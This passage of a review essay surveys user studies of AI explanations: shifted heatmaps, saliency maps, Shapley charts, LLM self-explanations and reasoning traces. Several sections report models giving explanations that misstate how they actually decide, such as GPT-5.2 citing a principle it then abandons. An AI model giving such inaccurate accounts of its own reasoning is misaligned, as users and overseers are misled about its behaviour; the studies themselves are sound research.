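If the Bayesian theory is right, both groups should give the answer they would have given without an explanation. If people learn from cases as in CoAX, the two groups should give opposite answers. The social accounts suggest that people will come up with a reason, such as surname length standing for nationality, and answer accordingly. The researchers could check this by asking participants for their reason, and by telling some of them in advance what the model uses the feature for. If being told this changes their answers,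 participants had probably been filling in the internal representation themselves.

Showing people the prediction in further cases would test the role of intuitions. If intuitions matter, people should agree with the prediction less often when the explanation cites the surname than when it cites education. This difference should disappear with invented features, such as the "plim" and "dorv" of an unknown mineral, because nobody knows which of them ought to matter. González and colleagues recommend fictitious subjects for a similar reason.

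The maps that participants mark at the beginning would also let us test whether readers compare an explanation with the one they would have given. If they do, their own maps should predict their answers better than the average of other people's maps, which Yang and colleagues used. If their own maps don't predict better, the theory may describe what people in general find plausible without describing how any one of them reasons.

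## Whether a more faithful explanation is better understood

Researchers who develop explanation methods mostly try to make them more faithful, assuming that people will then understand the model better. This assumption is hard to test with a real model, because nobody knows exactly how faithful a given heatmap is, and people often know enough about the subject to predict the model's output without it. Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing the data and the AI.

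### A heatmap with a known error

Participants saw a curve of 200 points and predicted whether an AI would assign it to Class A or Class B. Each curve was a random walk, which drifts up and down by chance, plus one added feature 30 points wide. The feature was a peak in Class A and a valley in Class B. The AI, which was not a trained model, always gave the class of the added feature, so the researchers knew exactly which part of the curve determined its answer.

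The feature is hard to spot by eye. Each step of the random walk has size 0.15, so over 30 steps the walk typically drifts by about 0.15 × √30 ≈ 0.8, almost the added peak's height of 1. Participants therefore needed the heatmap to find the right part of the curve. But the heatmap marked only where the feature was, and that location was random, so they still had to look at the curve there and work out that peaks and valleys mattered.

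Baer and colleagues controlled faithfulness by shifting the heatmap left or right. For about a quarter of the 200 participants, the heatmap overlapped completely with the feature. For the others, the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike in all four groups. Each person made 20 training predictions, with feedback on what the AI had answered, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. The heatmap stayed on the screen throughout.

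| Overlap with the feature | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation | People who named the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 of 48 |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. Accuracy was clearly lower with heatmaps at 70% and 55% overlap than with fully correct ones (100%). The result at 85% is inconclusive. Accuracy fell by an estimated 0.066, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017, so the true effect could be about three extra errors in 20 predictions or none.

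Few people in the group scored near its average of 0.690, because the scores have two peaks, one near chance and one at high accuracy. Of the 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, a score of 0.8 or more. Someone who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of doing this, so these 23 had almost certainly learned something. If they averaged 0.90, the other 28 must have averaged about 0.52, which is hardly better than guessing.

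With less faithful heatmaps, the successful group shrank and then disappeared. Nobody scored above 0.75 at 70% or 55% overlap. Guessing on 20 trials produces a standard deviation of about 0.11. The standard deviations in these two groups were only slightly higher, so most of the differences between their members could be luck. Baer and colleagues conclude that lower faithfulness reduced the number of people who could predict the AI, rather than making everyone a little worse at it.

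People who learned seem to have done so quickly. The group shown fully correct heatmaps had an average reliably above chance by the seventh training trial. The averages of the other three groups never got reliably above chance during training.

### A threshold or a floor

Accuracy was lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, but hardly differed between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold between 100% and 70%. People might tolerate small errors in an explanation but lose most of its benefit once the errors exceed some limit.

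However, a steady decline would produce much the same numbers. The first two steps lowered accuracy by 0.066 and 0.081, so a steady decline would lower it by about 0.07 at the third. But at 70% overlap the group's accuracy was already 0.544, only 0.044 above chance. The researchers could rule out a further loss of 0.10 or more, but such a loss would have put accuracy below chance. The flat part of the results may therefore be a floor, and with only four levels of overlap we can't tell whether there is also a threshold above it.

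In either case, the benefit disappeared while the heatmaps were still fairly accurate. A highlight placed at random would overlap with the feature by only about 15% on average. A heatmap with 55% overlap is far more accurate, but it was about as useful to participants as random guessing.

The geometry of the shift may explain why. At 55% overlap, the highlight is shifted by about 13 or 14 points. If the peak is symmetrical, its tip lies at the edge of the highlight, and the rest of the highlight covers one slope of the peak and a stretch of random walk. A highlight shifted to the right on a peak covers a falling slope, and so does a highlight shifted to the left on a valley. Since the direction of the shift was random, someone who judged by whether the highlighted curve rises or falls would be right half the time. "Trend" was one of the wrong rules that participants described.

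This suggests that the less faithful heatmaps drew attention to the wrong thing, although they still contained some useful information, since a person who knew about the shift could have looked at the edges of the highlight. But every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a poor one is worse than none. Accuracy without a heatmap would presumably also be close to chance, so any harm would be hard to detect.

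### Predicting the AI without knowing its rule

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI had used. Of the 23 people who saw fully correct heatmaps and scored at least 0.8 on prediction, only 12 named the rule. Another 9 described a different rule, and 2 reported no pattern.

Some of them may have known the rule but had trouble putting it into words, since few people have practice describing curves. Others may have learned a habit that worked while the heatmap was on the screen, without forming an accurate idea of the AI. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and the comparison was exploratory.

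Knowing the rule did not always lead to a high score either. With fully correct heatmaps (100% overlap), 14 people named the rule and 12 of them scored at least 0.8. At 85% overlap, 17 people named it, but only 8 of them scored that high. Perhaps people can still discover the rule when the heatmap is slightly shifted, but find it harder to apply to each new curve. The numbers are small, though, and the coders counted even a brief mention of "peaks" as correct.

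A few participants described only the heatmap and not the curve, for example by saying that the AI focused on the hot areas. There were 6, 1, 7 and 9 of them in the four groups, ordered from the most to the least faithful heatmaps. These participants may not have known how to use a heatmap at all, and a more faithful one would not fix that.

Participants' sense of understanding fell much less than their accuracy. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. At 70% overlap 40% agreed, and at 55% overlap 37% did, even though only 2 of those 48 people could name the rule.

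When the heatmaps were fully correct, people who felt they understood also tended to predict better. The correlations between the five self-ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 in this group and were mostly near zero in the others. This is unsurprising at 70% and 55% overlap, because if nearly everyone is guessing, their scores differ by luck, which people can't predict when they rate themselves. The result at 85% is more worrying, because some people in that group did predict better than others and their ratings mostly failed to reflect it.

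### How far the result extends

Baer and colleagues tested one kind of error, a highlight of the right size in slightly the wrong place. Real heatmaps can also mark the right region faintly, or mark it together with several irrelevant ones. Readers might cope better with these errors because the tip of the peak would still be in the middle of a marked area. They might also cope worse because they would have more areas to check.

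The simulated AI was also never wrong, so a faithful heatmap marked what mattered both for the AI and for the correct answer. When a real model relies on something irrelevant to the correct answer, a heatmap that correctly marks it may strike people as a mistake. Baer and colleagues recommend varying the accuracy of the AI and the faithfulness of the explanation separately.

It is also unclear where real explanations would fall on their scale. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) tested explanations against a known answer. It gave film reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in reviews with the other. Only the articles could reveal the label, and the model learned to predict it with over 97% accuracy. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the model's attention weight, which people often display as an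 explanation, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. If a share of attention is at all comparable to overlap on a curve, some displays in common use are much less faithful than the worst heatmaps in their experiment, though other methods may do far better.

Three earlier experiments also manipulated whether explanations were right. As Baer and colleagues describe them, Morrison and colleagues had people identify birds with an AI's help, Spitzer and colleagues used architectural styles, and Cabitza and colleagues used logic puzzles. Wrong explanations generally made people's answers worse, and in the architecture study people also did worse when they later worked alone. But these experiments compared right explanations only with clearly wrong ones, and they measured how well people solved the task. People can do worse at a task because they trusted bad advice, without understanding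 the model any less.

### What people learned from maps of photographs

Before 2026, most of the evidence came from photographs and real image classifiers, and the early results were discouraging. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports a test with 50 crowdworkers. The researchers had controlled the models' training data, so they knew roughly which of two concepts was more important to each model. The workers looked at four images with their saliency maps and chose the more important concept. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

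The 52% average combines results for two types of saliency map. Whenever one type led people to the right concept, the other did not. So people were probably drawing conclusions from the maps rather than just guessing, and their conclusions depended on which type they saw.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that saliency maps helped people notice particular image features a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting the network's output for new images.

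Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) ran the largest of these studies, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of about 240 in each of three tasks. Each participant studied five photographs with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and repeated this process for a total of three rounds. Some participants saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. Those participants therefore had to learn a rule from the maps and apply it without them, which is harder than predicting from a heatmap on the screen.

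In the first task, the model was meant to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that laypeople can't easily tell apart by shape. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The husky and fox tasks used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model answers, so that people who simply named the animal would be right only half the time.

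The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three tests, for some of the groups of about 30 people.

| Map during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control, made without the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradients | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

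SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the photograph. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network and marks broad areas. In the husky task, people did significantly better with either of these, or with a method that covers up parts of the image, than with no map. In the leaf task, they did significantly better than with no map when they had plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. None of the six methods that Colin and colleagues tested helped in the fox task.

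The control map marked whatever stands out visually in a photograph. This is a useful comparison because *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) had found that some existing methods produce maps that depend on neither the model nor its training data, much like an edge detector. People can't learn anything about a model from such a map, however convincing it looks. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, and a review of user studies, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), repeats this. But the evidence is weak. The control group scored three or four points lower than the group without maps in two tasks and slightly higher in the third. With about 30 people per group, these differences could easily be chance.

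### What the successful cases had in common

In the husky task, the model repeatedly used one cue, the snow, which was easy to see once someone had pointed it out. A person who sees the snow marked in a few photographs can guess the rule and apply it to a new photograph without a map. People were unlikely to find this rule unaided because they naturally look at the animal. The leaf task is similar, since the maps could direct laypeople to veins and edges they would otherwise have ignored. In the question-answering experiment by González and colleagues, the highlighted words likewise helped people predict a model with a strange but simple rule.

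Different maps may suit different rules. Grad-CAM, which marks broad areas, did best when the model relied on the background. Plain gradients helped little with the huskies but were among the best maps for the leaves, where the useful details were small. This is only a guess, but it would explain why no method was best in every task.

In the fox task, viewers needed to know more than which regions the model used. Colin and colleagues give the example of a map that marks an animal's ears. The map shows that the ears matter, but not whether the model responds to their pointed tips or broad base, which the viewer needs to know if both animals have similar ears. The researchers used software that approximates human judgements of visual similarity to compare the marked regions of the two classes. The more alike the regions looked, the less the maps helped, and in the fox task the regions looked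 alike with every method.

Most of this pattern comes from differences between three tasks, which also differ in subject, model and difficulty, so the evidence is weaker than the strong correlation suggests. A visible difference is also not always enough. In the experiment with curves, more than half of the people with perfectly placed heatmaps scored below 0.8, even though a peak and a valley look very different. People already have words for snow and grass, which perhaps makes it easier to notice what the marked regions share.

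### Do faithfulness metrics predict understanding?

Colin and colleagues also measured the faithfulness of each method with a deletion test, a form of erasure that starts with the most strongly marked pixels. The more faithful methods were, if anything, slightly less useful.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, similarly found that automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people and an AI classified images together. Maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar images from the training data. In telling dog breeds apart, teams of people and AI that used maps did worse than the AI alone. But the study measured joint performance, and people could often succeed by recognizing what was in the photograph, even when the map marked the wrong place. Its results are therefore weak evidence of whether the maps helped anyone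 understand the model.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three saliency methods by asking people about the model itself. It analysed answers from 166 people, nearly all with degrees in information or communication technology. Each person saw maps from one method: Grad-CAM; guided backpropagation, whose maps mostly pick out edges; or LIME, which alters parts of an image to see how the output changes and then marks whole segments. For each of 12 classes, participants looked at three photographs with their maps. They estimated how often the model classifies that class correctly, and predicted whether it would be right about six more photographs.

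| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps estimated the model's accuracy best, and they made significantly fewer wrong predictions than those who saw LIME maps. Guided backpropagation had the best values on four of seven mathematical metrics. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. The three kinds of measure therefore don't all favor the same method, but the differences between the groups are small, and no group worked without maps. An error rate of 37% might be no better than always answering "correct", which would be wrong only 25% of the time if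 the model was right about three quarters of the photographs.

Kares and colleagues also tested whether people estimated accuracy better for the classes whose maps had better metric values. They ran 21 tests, one for each combination of seven metrics and three methods. Twelve were significant, but in seven of these, better metric values accompanied worse estimates.

This evidence against the metrics may be weaker than it looks. Two of the seven surprises concern a measure of sparseness on which the researchers treat lower values as more concise. Read that way, guided backpropagation has the least concise maps, even though they consist mostly of thin edges and by another metric they are the most concise. Higher values may instead mean more concise maps, in which case seven of the 12 results would be in the expected direction.

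The tests also treat many people's answers about the same 12 classes as if they were largely independent. If one class is hard to judge for an unrelated reason, everyone in a group will do badly on it, and any metric that happens to be high for that class will seem to predict errors. For example, someone who ignores the maps and always estimates an accuracy of 80% makes no error on a class where the model is 80% accurate, but is off by 30 points on a class where it is right half the time.

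The metric with the clearest relationship to people's estimates measures how much of a map falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object, not how faithful the map is. Better values went with better estimates for two of the three methods. *AttributionLab* (2023) explains why agreement with such boxes can mislead as a test of faithfulness. A network may use something other than the object, and a map that marks the object is then wrong. But a map inside the box could still help a person estimate accuracy, because a model that uses the dog in an image to classify it is probably right that the image shows a dog.

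### Why comparing methods cannot isolate faithfulness

Methods that differ in faithfulness also differ in how their maps look. Grad-CAM produces smooth patches, guided backpropagation produces thin edges, and LIME cuts out segments. In Kares and colleagues' study, the photograph was clearly visible behind the Grad-CAM maps, faint behind the LIME maps, and absent behind the guided backpropagation maps. The researchers acknowledge that the visible photograph may have helped the Grad-CAM group, although everyone also saw the original above each map.

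Differences in legibility can hide the benefit of faithfulness. Suppose, for illustration, that perfect faithfulness would add 20 points to people's accuracy and perfect legibility would add 30, with proportionally smaller gains for lower scores. A method that scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.3 for legibility then adds 18 + 9 = 27 points, while one that scores 0.6 and 0.9 adds 12 + 27 = 39. Greater faithfulness always helps in this example, but a researcher who compared only faithfulness with accuracy would conclude that it does harm, because the less faithful method is more legible.

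These studies compare few methods. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so a real but moderate relationship would usually go undetected. The metrics are also uncertain measures of faithfulness. In the table above, the deletion score ranks guided backpropagation first and the insertion score ranks it last, although researchers use both to measure the same property. Colin and colleagues point out that such tests need some way of removing pixels, and will favour methods that remove pixels the same way internally. People's predictions could therefore follow true faithfulness quite closely and still show no relationship with a metric that measures it badly.

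The experiment with shifted heatmaps avoids these problems, because only the position of the highlight changed and the researchers knew by how much. Its evidence that faithfulness matters is therefore stronger than the image studies' evidence that it does not. However, the experiment covered only one simple rule and an unfamiliar type of data.

### The same chart with different numbers

Another way to control appearance is to show every explanation in the same display. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, did this with eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for absent features. In 3,735 reviews, 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, decided whether cases such as loan applications and financial transactions were risks. They saw the model's score either with a bar chart of contributions or without an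 explanation.

The table gives odds ratios for three of the eight versions. An odds ratio of 1.5 means that the odds of a correct decision, or of a higher rating, were 1.5 times as high. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average explanation.

| What replaces absent features | Deletion score (lower is better) | Correct decision | Clarity | Confidence |
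|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 0.16 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values that fit the features present | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

Analysts found the version with the best deletion score the least clear. Across all eight versions, none of the standard metrics was positively associated with clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which researchers often assume are easier to understand, were associated with lower confidence. All versions used the same bars and colours, so visual style can't explain these differences.

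No version significantly improved the analysts' decisions, but several made the analysts more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, in which people rely on a system too readily. The result is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that analysts followed the model more often when it was wrong.

These results concern decisions, and Chen and colleagues' argument implies that an analyst could understand the model perfectly without making better decisions. To test whether any of the eight versions improved understanding, the researchers would have had to hide the model's score and ask the analysts to predict it.

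## What readers take from a model's explanation in words

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain their answers in ordinary prose. People who have never learned to read a heatmap can still read these explanations, so it might seem that they need no training to understand them.

Sentences can also convey things that a heatmap cannot show. Suppose a language model rates the review "not good" as negative and explains that "not" reversed the effect of "good". This explanation would be true of the first of the earlier invented review models, in which the two words interact, but false of the second, in which each word has a fixed effect. A true explanation in words would therefore distinguish the two models, even though their heatmaps are identical.

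However, nothing guarantees that the sentence is true. Software calculates a Shapley value from the model's outputs, whereas a language model writes an explanation the way it writes any other text, one likely word after another. The explanation may misreport the model, as it would if the second review model wrote that "not" had reversed "good". The reader may also misread the explanation, for example by concluding from a true one that "not" lowers the rating of every review. Careful reading doesn't protect against a false explanation, so it matters which error has occurred.

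### Predicting a model from what it says

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed a test called counterfactual simulatability. An explanation scores higher the more accurately people who have read it can predict the model's answers to related questions. These questions are called "counterfactual" because they are altered versions of the original one. The alterations need not change the model's output, as they must in a counterfactual explanation.

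The main measure is precision. If C* is the set of new questions whose answers people can infer from the explanation, then

precision = (questions in C* where the inferred answer matches the model's answer) / (all questions in C*)

The paper illustrates the idea with a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The table adds some invented answers.

| New question | Answer inferred from the explanation | Model's answer |
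|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | yes | yes |
| Can robins fly? | yes | yes |
| Can penguins fly? | yes | no |
| Can ostriches fly? | yes | no |
| Can bats fly? | cannot infer | yes |

The question about bats is excluded, so the precision is 2/4, or 50%. The explanation is inaccurate, because the model evidently doesn't apply the rule that all birds can fly. A reader who concluded that the model would answer "no" for bats would be misreading the explanation, since a rule about birds implies nothing about other animals.

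A reader who ignored the explanation and relied on general knowledge would have predicted all five answers correctly. Chen, Zhong and colleagues therefore told their annotators to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and to use their own knowledge only for what it left out. Annotators also had to pass a qualifying test. Because these readers are careful and trust the explanation, precision mostly measures whether the explanation describes the model correctly.

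GPT-4 once answered that it is hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that people in Muslim-majority Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no". The explanation was coherent and gave correct background information, but it misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

On yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77%, and GPT-4's had 81–84%. Precision differed little between explanations written before the answer (a chain of thought) and justifications written afterwards. As a check, the researchers made the models argue for the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

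Some of the remaining errors may come from the readers. After seeing a model compare the lifespans of monkeys and humans, some annotators thought they could infer its answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" and others didn't. Agreement between annotators was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.50, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues also found almost no correlation (about 0.02) between an explanation's precision and how plausible people found it. They conclude that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more informative. That may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because each explanation's precision was measured on so few questions. The researchers generated ten new questions per explanation, and people could answer roughly six of them from the explanation. With six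 questions, a precision of 80% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which is larger than the differences between the models and methods in the study and would hide a moderate relationship.

The test is also easiest to apply to questions with few possible answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that if a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that the summary will mention the event but can't predict how it will be worded.

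### Newer models

High precision doesn't show that an explanation helped, since people might have predicted the same answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead compared predictions made with and without the explanation. Their measure is the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

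If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the normalized gain is 10/30, or about 33%. A negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease from a short description and explained why. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in at most two features. The explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with normalized gains of 11–37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

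However, the researchers called 5–15% of the explanations highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who took the stated principle seriously would have predicted that it would go straight again, so the error came from an inaccurate explanation, not from misreading.

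In the task of predicting people's incomes, changes to education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes to sex, race and age made no difference. Such cases therefore aren't necessarily evidence of hidden social biases. Mayne and colleagues think most of the failures happen because complicated criteria are hard to put into words.

Stranger behaviour seems harder to explain. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a small programming function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

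In one test, three tools that describe a model's internal activity all failed to help another language model predict which edits would change the first model's behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them. One tool stated this link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the model's behaviour. As with a heatmap, readers had to infer the link themselves. Training models to explain their own behaviour in sentences gave mixed results.

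These findings may be compatible with the more favourable ones, since the heart-disease cases were routine classifications with a few features, whereas Karvonen and colleagues selected surprising behaviour. But the readers in both studies were language models, and people may get less from the same text.

### When people make the predictions

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. In the first phase, participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one. In the second, they also saw its explanation.

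Participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth describe this as a modest improvement, but a difference this small could easily be chance. Practice may have contributed to both increases, because the explanations came second.

The volunteers' comments suggest why they gained so little. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also settled the new question. One volunteer read that some American pupils qualify for free school lunches, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations didn't mention the condition that had changed, which left volunteers unsure what to predict.

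Some participants relied too much on a plausible detail. One noticed that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would classify police officers' work as dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case of people abandoning a correct prediction because of an explanation that was persuasive but didn't determine the answer. This is a reading error, similar to the one people made when they drew conclusions from charts of credit scores that were outside the charts' scope.

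Language models gained much more from the same kind of explanation than people did. Averaged over types of explanation and question, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for the stronger of two models and about 30 for the weaker. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In the 2023 study, by contrast, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Those annotators had passed a test and followed strict rules about what they could infer, whereas the volunteers could reason as they liked. Tests that use language models as readers may therefore be a reasonable guide to what a careful person could learn from an explanation, but a poor one to what most people will learn.

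### How sure the model sounds

People also use an explanation to judge whether the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these judgements with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. The 301 participants saw questions with a model's answers and explanations, but not the calculated confidence, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

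The researchers compared people and models on two measures. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual accuracy. If people give a probability of 90% to a set of answers and only 60% are correct, the error for that set is 0.30. Calibration in this sense is different from a calibrated reading of a heatmap. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

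| Measure | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Discrimination, PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

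With the default explanations, people could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, although the model's own confidence separated them fairly well. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o correctly answered about 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment, so someone who knew its usual accuracy would have overestimated it here. The choice of questions doesn't so easily explain why people had trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones, since the model's confidence separated them much better on the same questions.

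In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. Participants' confidence closely followed the wording. This suggests that the default explanations largely caused the gap, since people respond to doubt when an explanation includes it.

Readers responded less reasonably to the length of the explanations. Long explanations by GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while the shortest versions gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Across the three models, people were more confident after longer explanations but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest versions. This was the readers' mistake, much like that of the people who judged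 longer words in a heatmap to be more important.

In the last column of the table, where the wording matched the model's confidence, both measures improved for all three models. Steyvers and colleagues got these results by keeping only the judgements from the second experiment where the wording happened to match. They did not run an experiment in which it always matched. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on those data, which slightly overstates the benefit. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still better than with default explanations.

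Better wording can't make a model's confidence any better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so a reader who understood that confidence perfectly would still trust many wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published estimates of this ability, called discrimination, mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce its errors to 5%.

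### Reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Readers may trust this text more than a justification written afterwards, because the model has it available while working out the answer. In a survey of nine experienced users for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight said they sometimes or often review the reasoning. But developers train these models largely by rewarding correct final answers, and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test directly whether the reasoning is valid.

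Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning text influenced later ones. They used 15 school-level maths problems and two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. To measure influence, they deleted one earlier sentence and had the model rewrite the later one. If the meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced the later one. The model always chose its most probable next word, so random variation could not cause the change. Another language model rated how similar the two versions were, and the researchers used only clear cases.

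Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. In each, they saw a model's reasoning up to a target sentence and chose which one of four earlier sentences would change the target if deleted. As a hint, they also saw how the changed sentence would begin.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Those who took longer, had a technical education or used AI more often did no better. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only 40% of these questions. Someone guessing on 25 questions would get at least 40% right about 7% of the time.

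Participants were right 38% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3, a large difference that the average hides. A score below chance suggests that people were drawn to the wrong sentences rather than merely unsure. With only about 25 questions per model, though, a few unusual questions could account for much of the difference.

In one problem, every second glass in a shop costs 60% of the usual $5. DeepSeek-R1 worked out the total for 16 glasses and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this question depended on an earlier sentence calculating the reduced price, but it depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model would have gone straight on to state the total. Those opening words would hardly have led a person writing the same text to doubt the sum.

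This happens mainly because people misread the text. It contains no claims about which sentence led to which, and people supply the links they would expect in human writing. But the test may exaggerate how badly they misunderstand the model, because deleting a sentence often removes no information. The model still has the original problem, and the reasoning repeats many of its facts. In a question about sheep, the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get the number in Charleston. Most participants thought it depended on an earlier statement that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The test counted this as wrong, but the model had repeated the fact just before the target sentence, so deleting the first mention made little difference.

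The changed sentence may also be another way of reaching the same answer. Because the model always picked its most probable next word, a slight shift in probability between two almost equally likely sentences would count as full influence. The experiment shows that people can't predict the effect of deleting a sentence, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstand which facts the answer depends on.

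Levy and colleagues conclude that people should investigate reasoning text and not take it at face value. That seems right for readers who want to know why a model wrote what it did. Checking a solution is easier, because a reader can find an arithmetic mistake without knowing what caused it. A user study in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tests this ability to check solutions by asking people to mark the step where an incorrect solution goes wrong. Researchers could test whether people understand what an answer depends on by changing a fact, such as the price of a glass, everywhere it appears and asking which later sentences would change.

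## How to test whether an explanation has been understood

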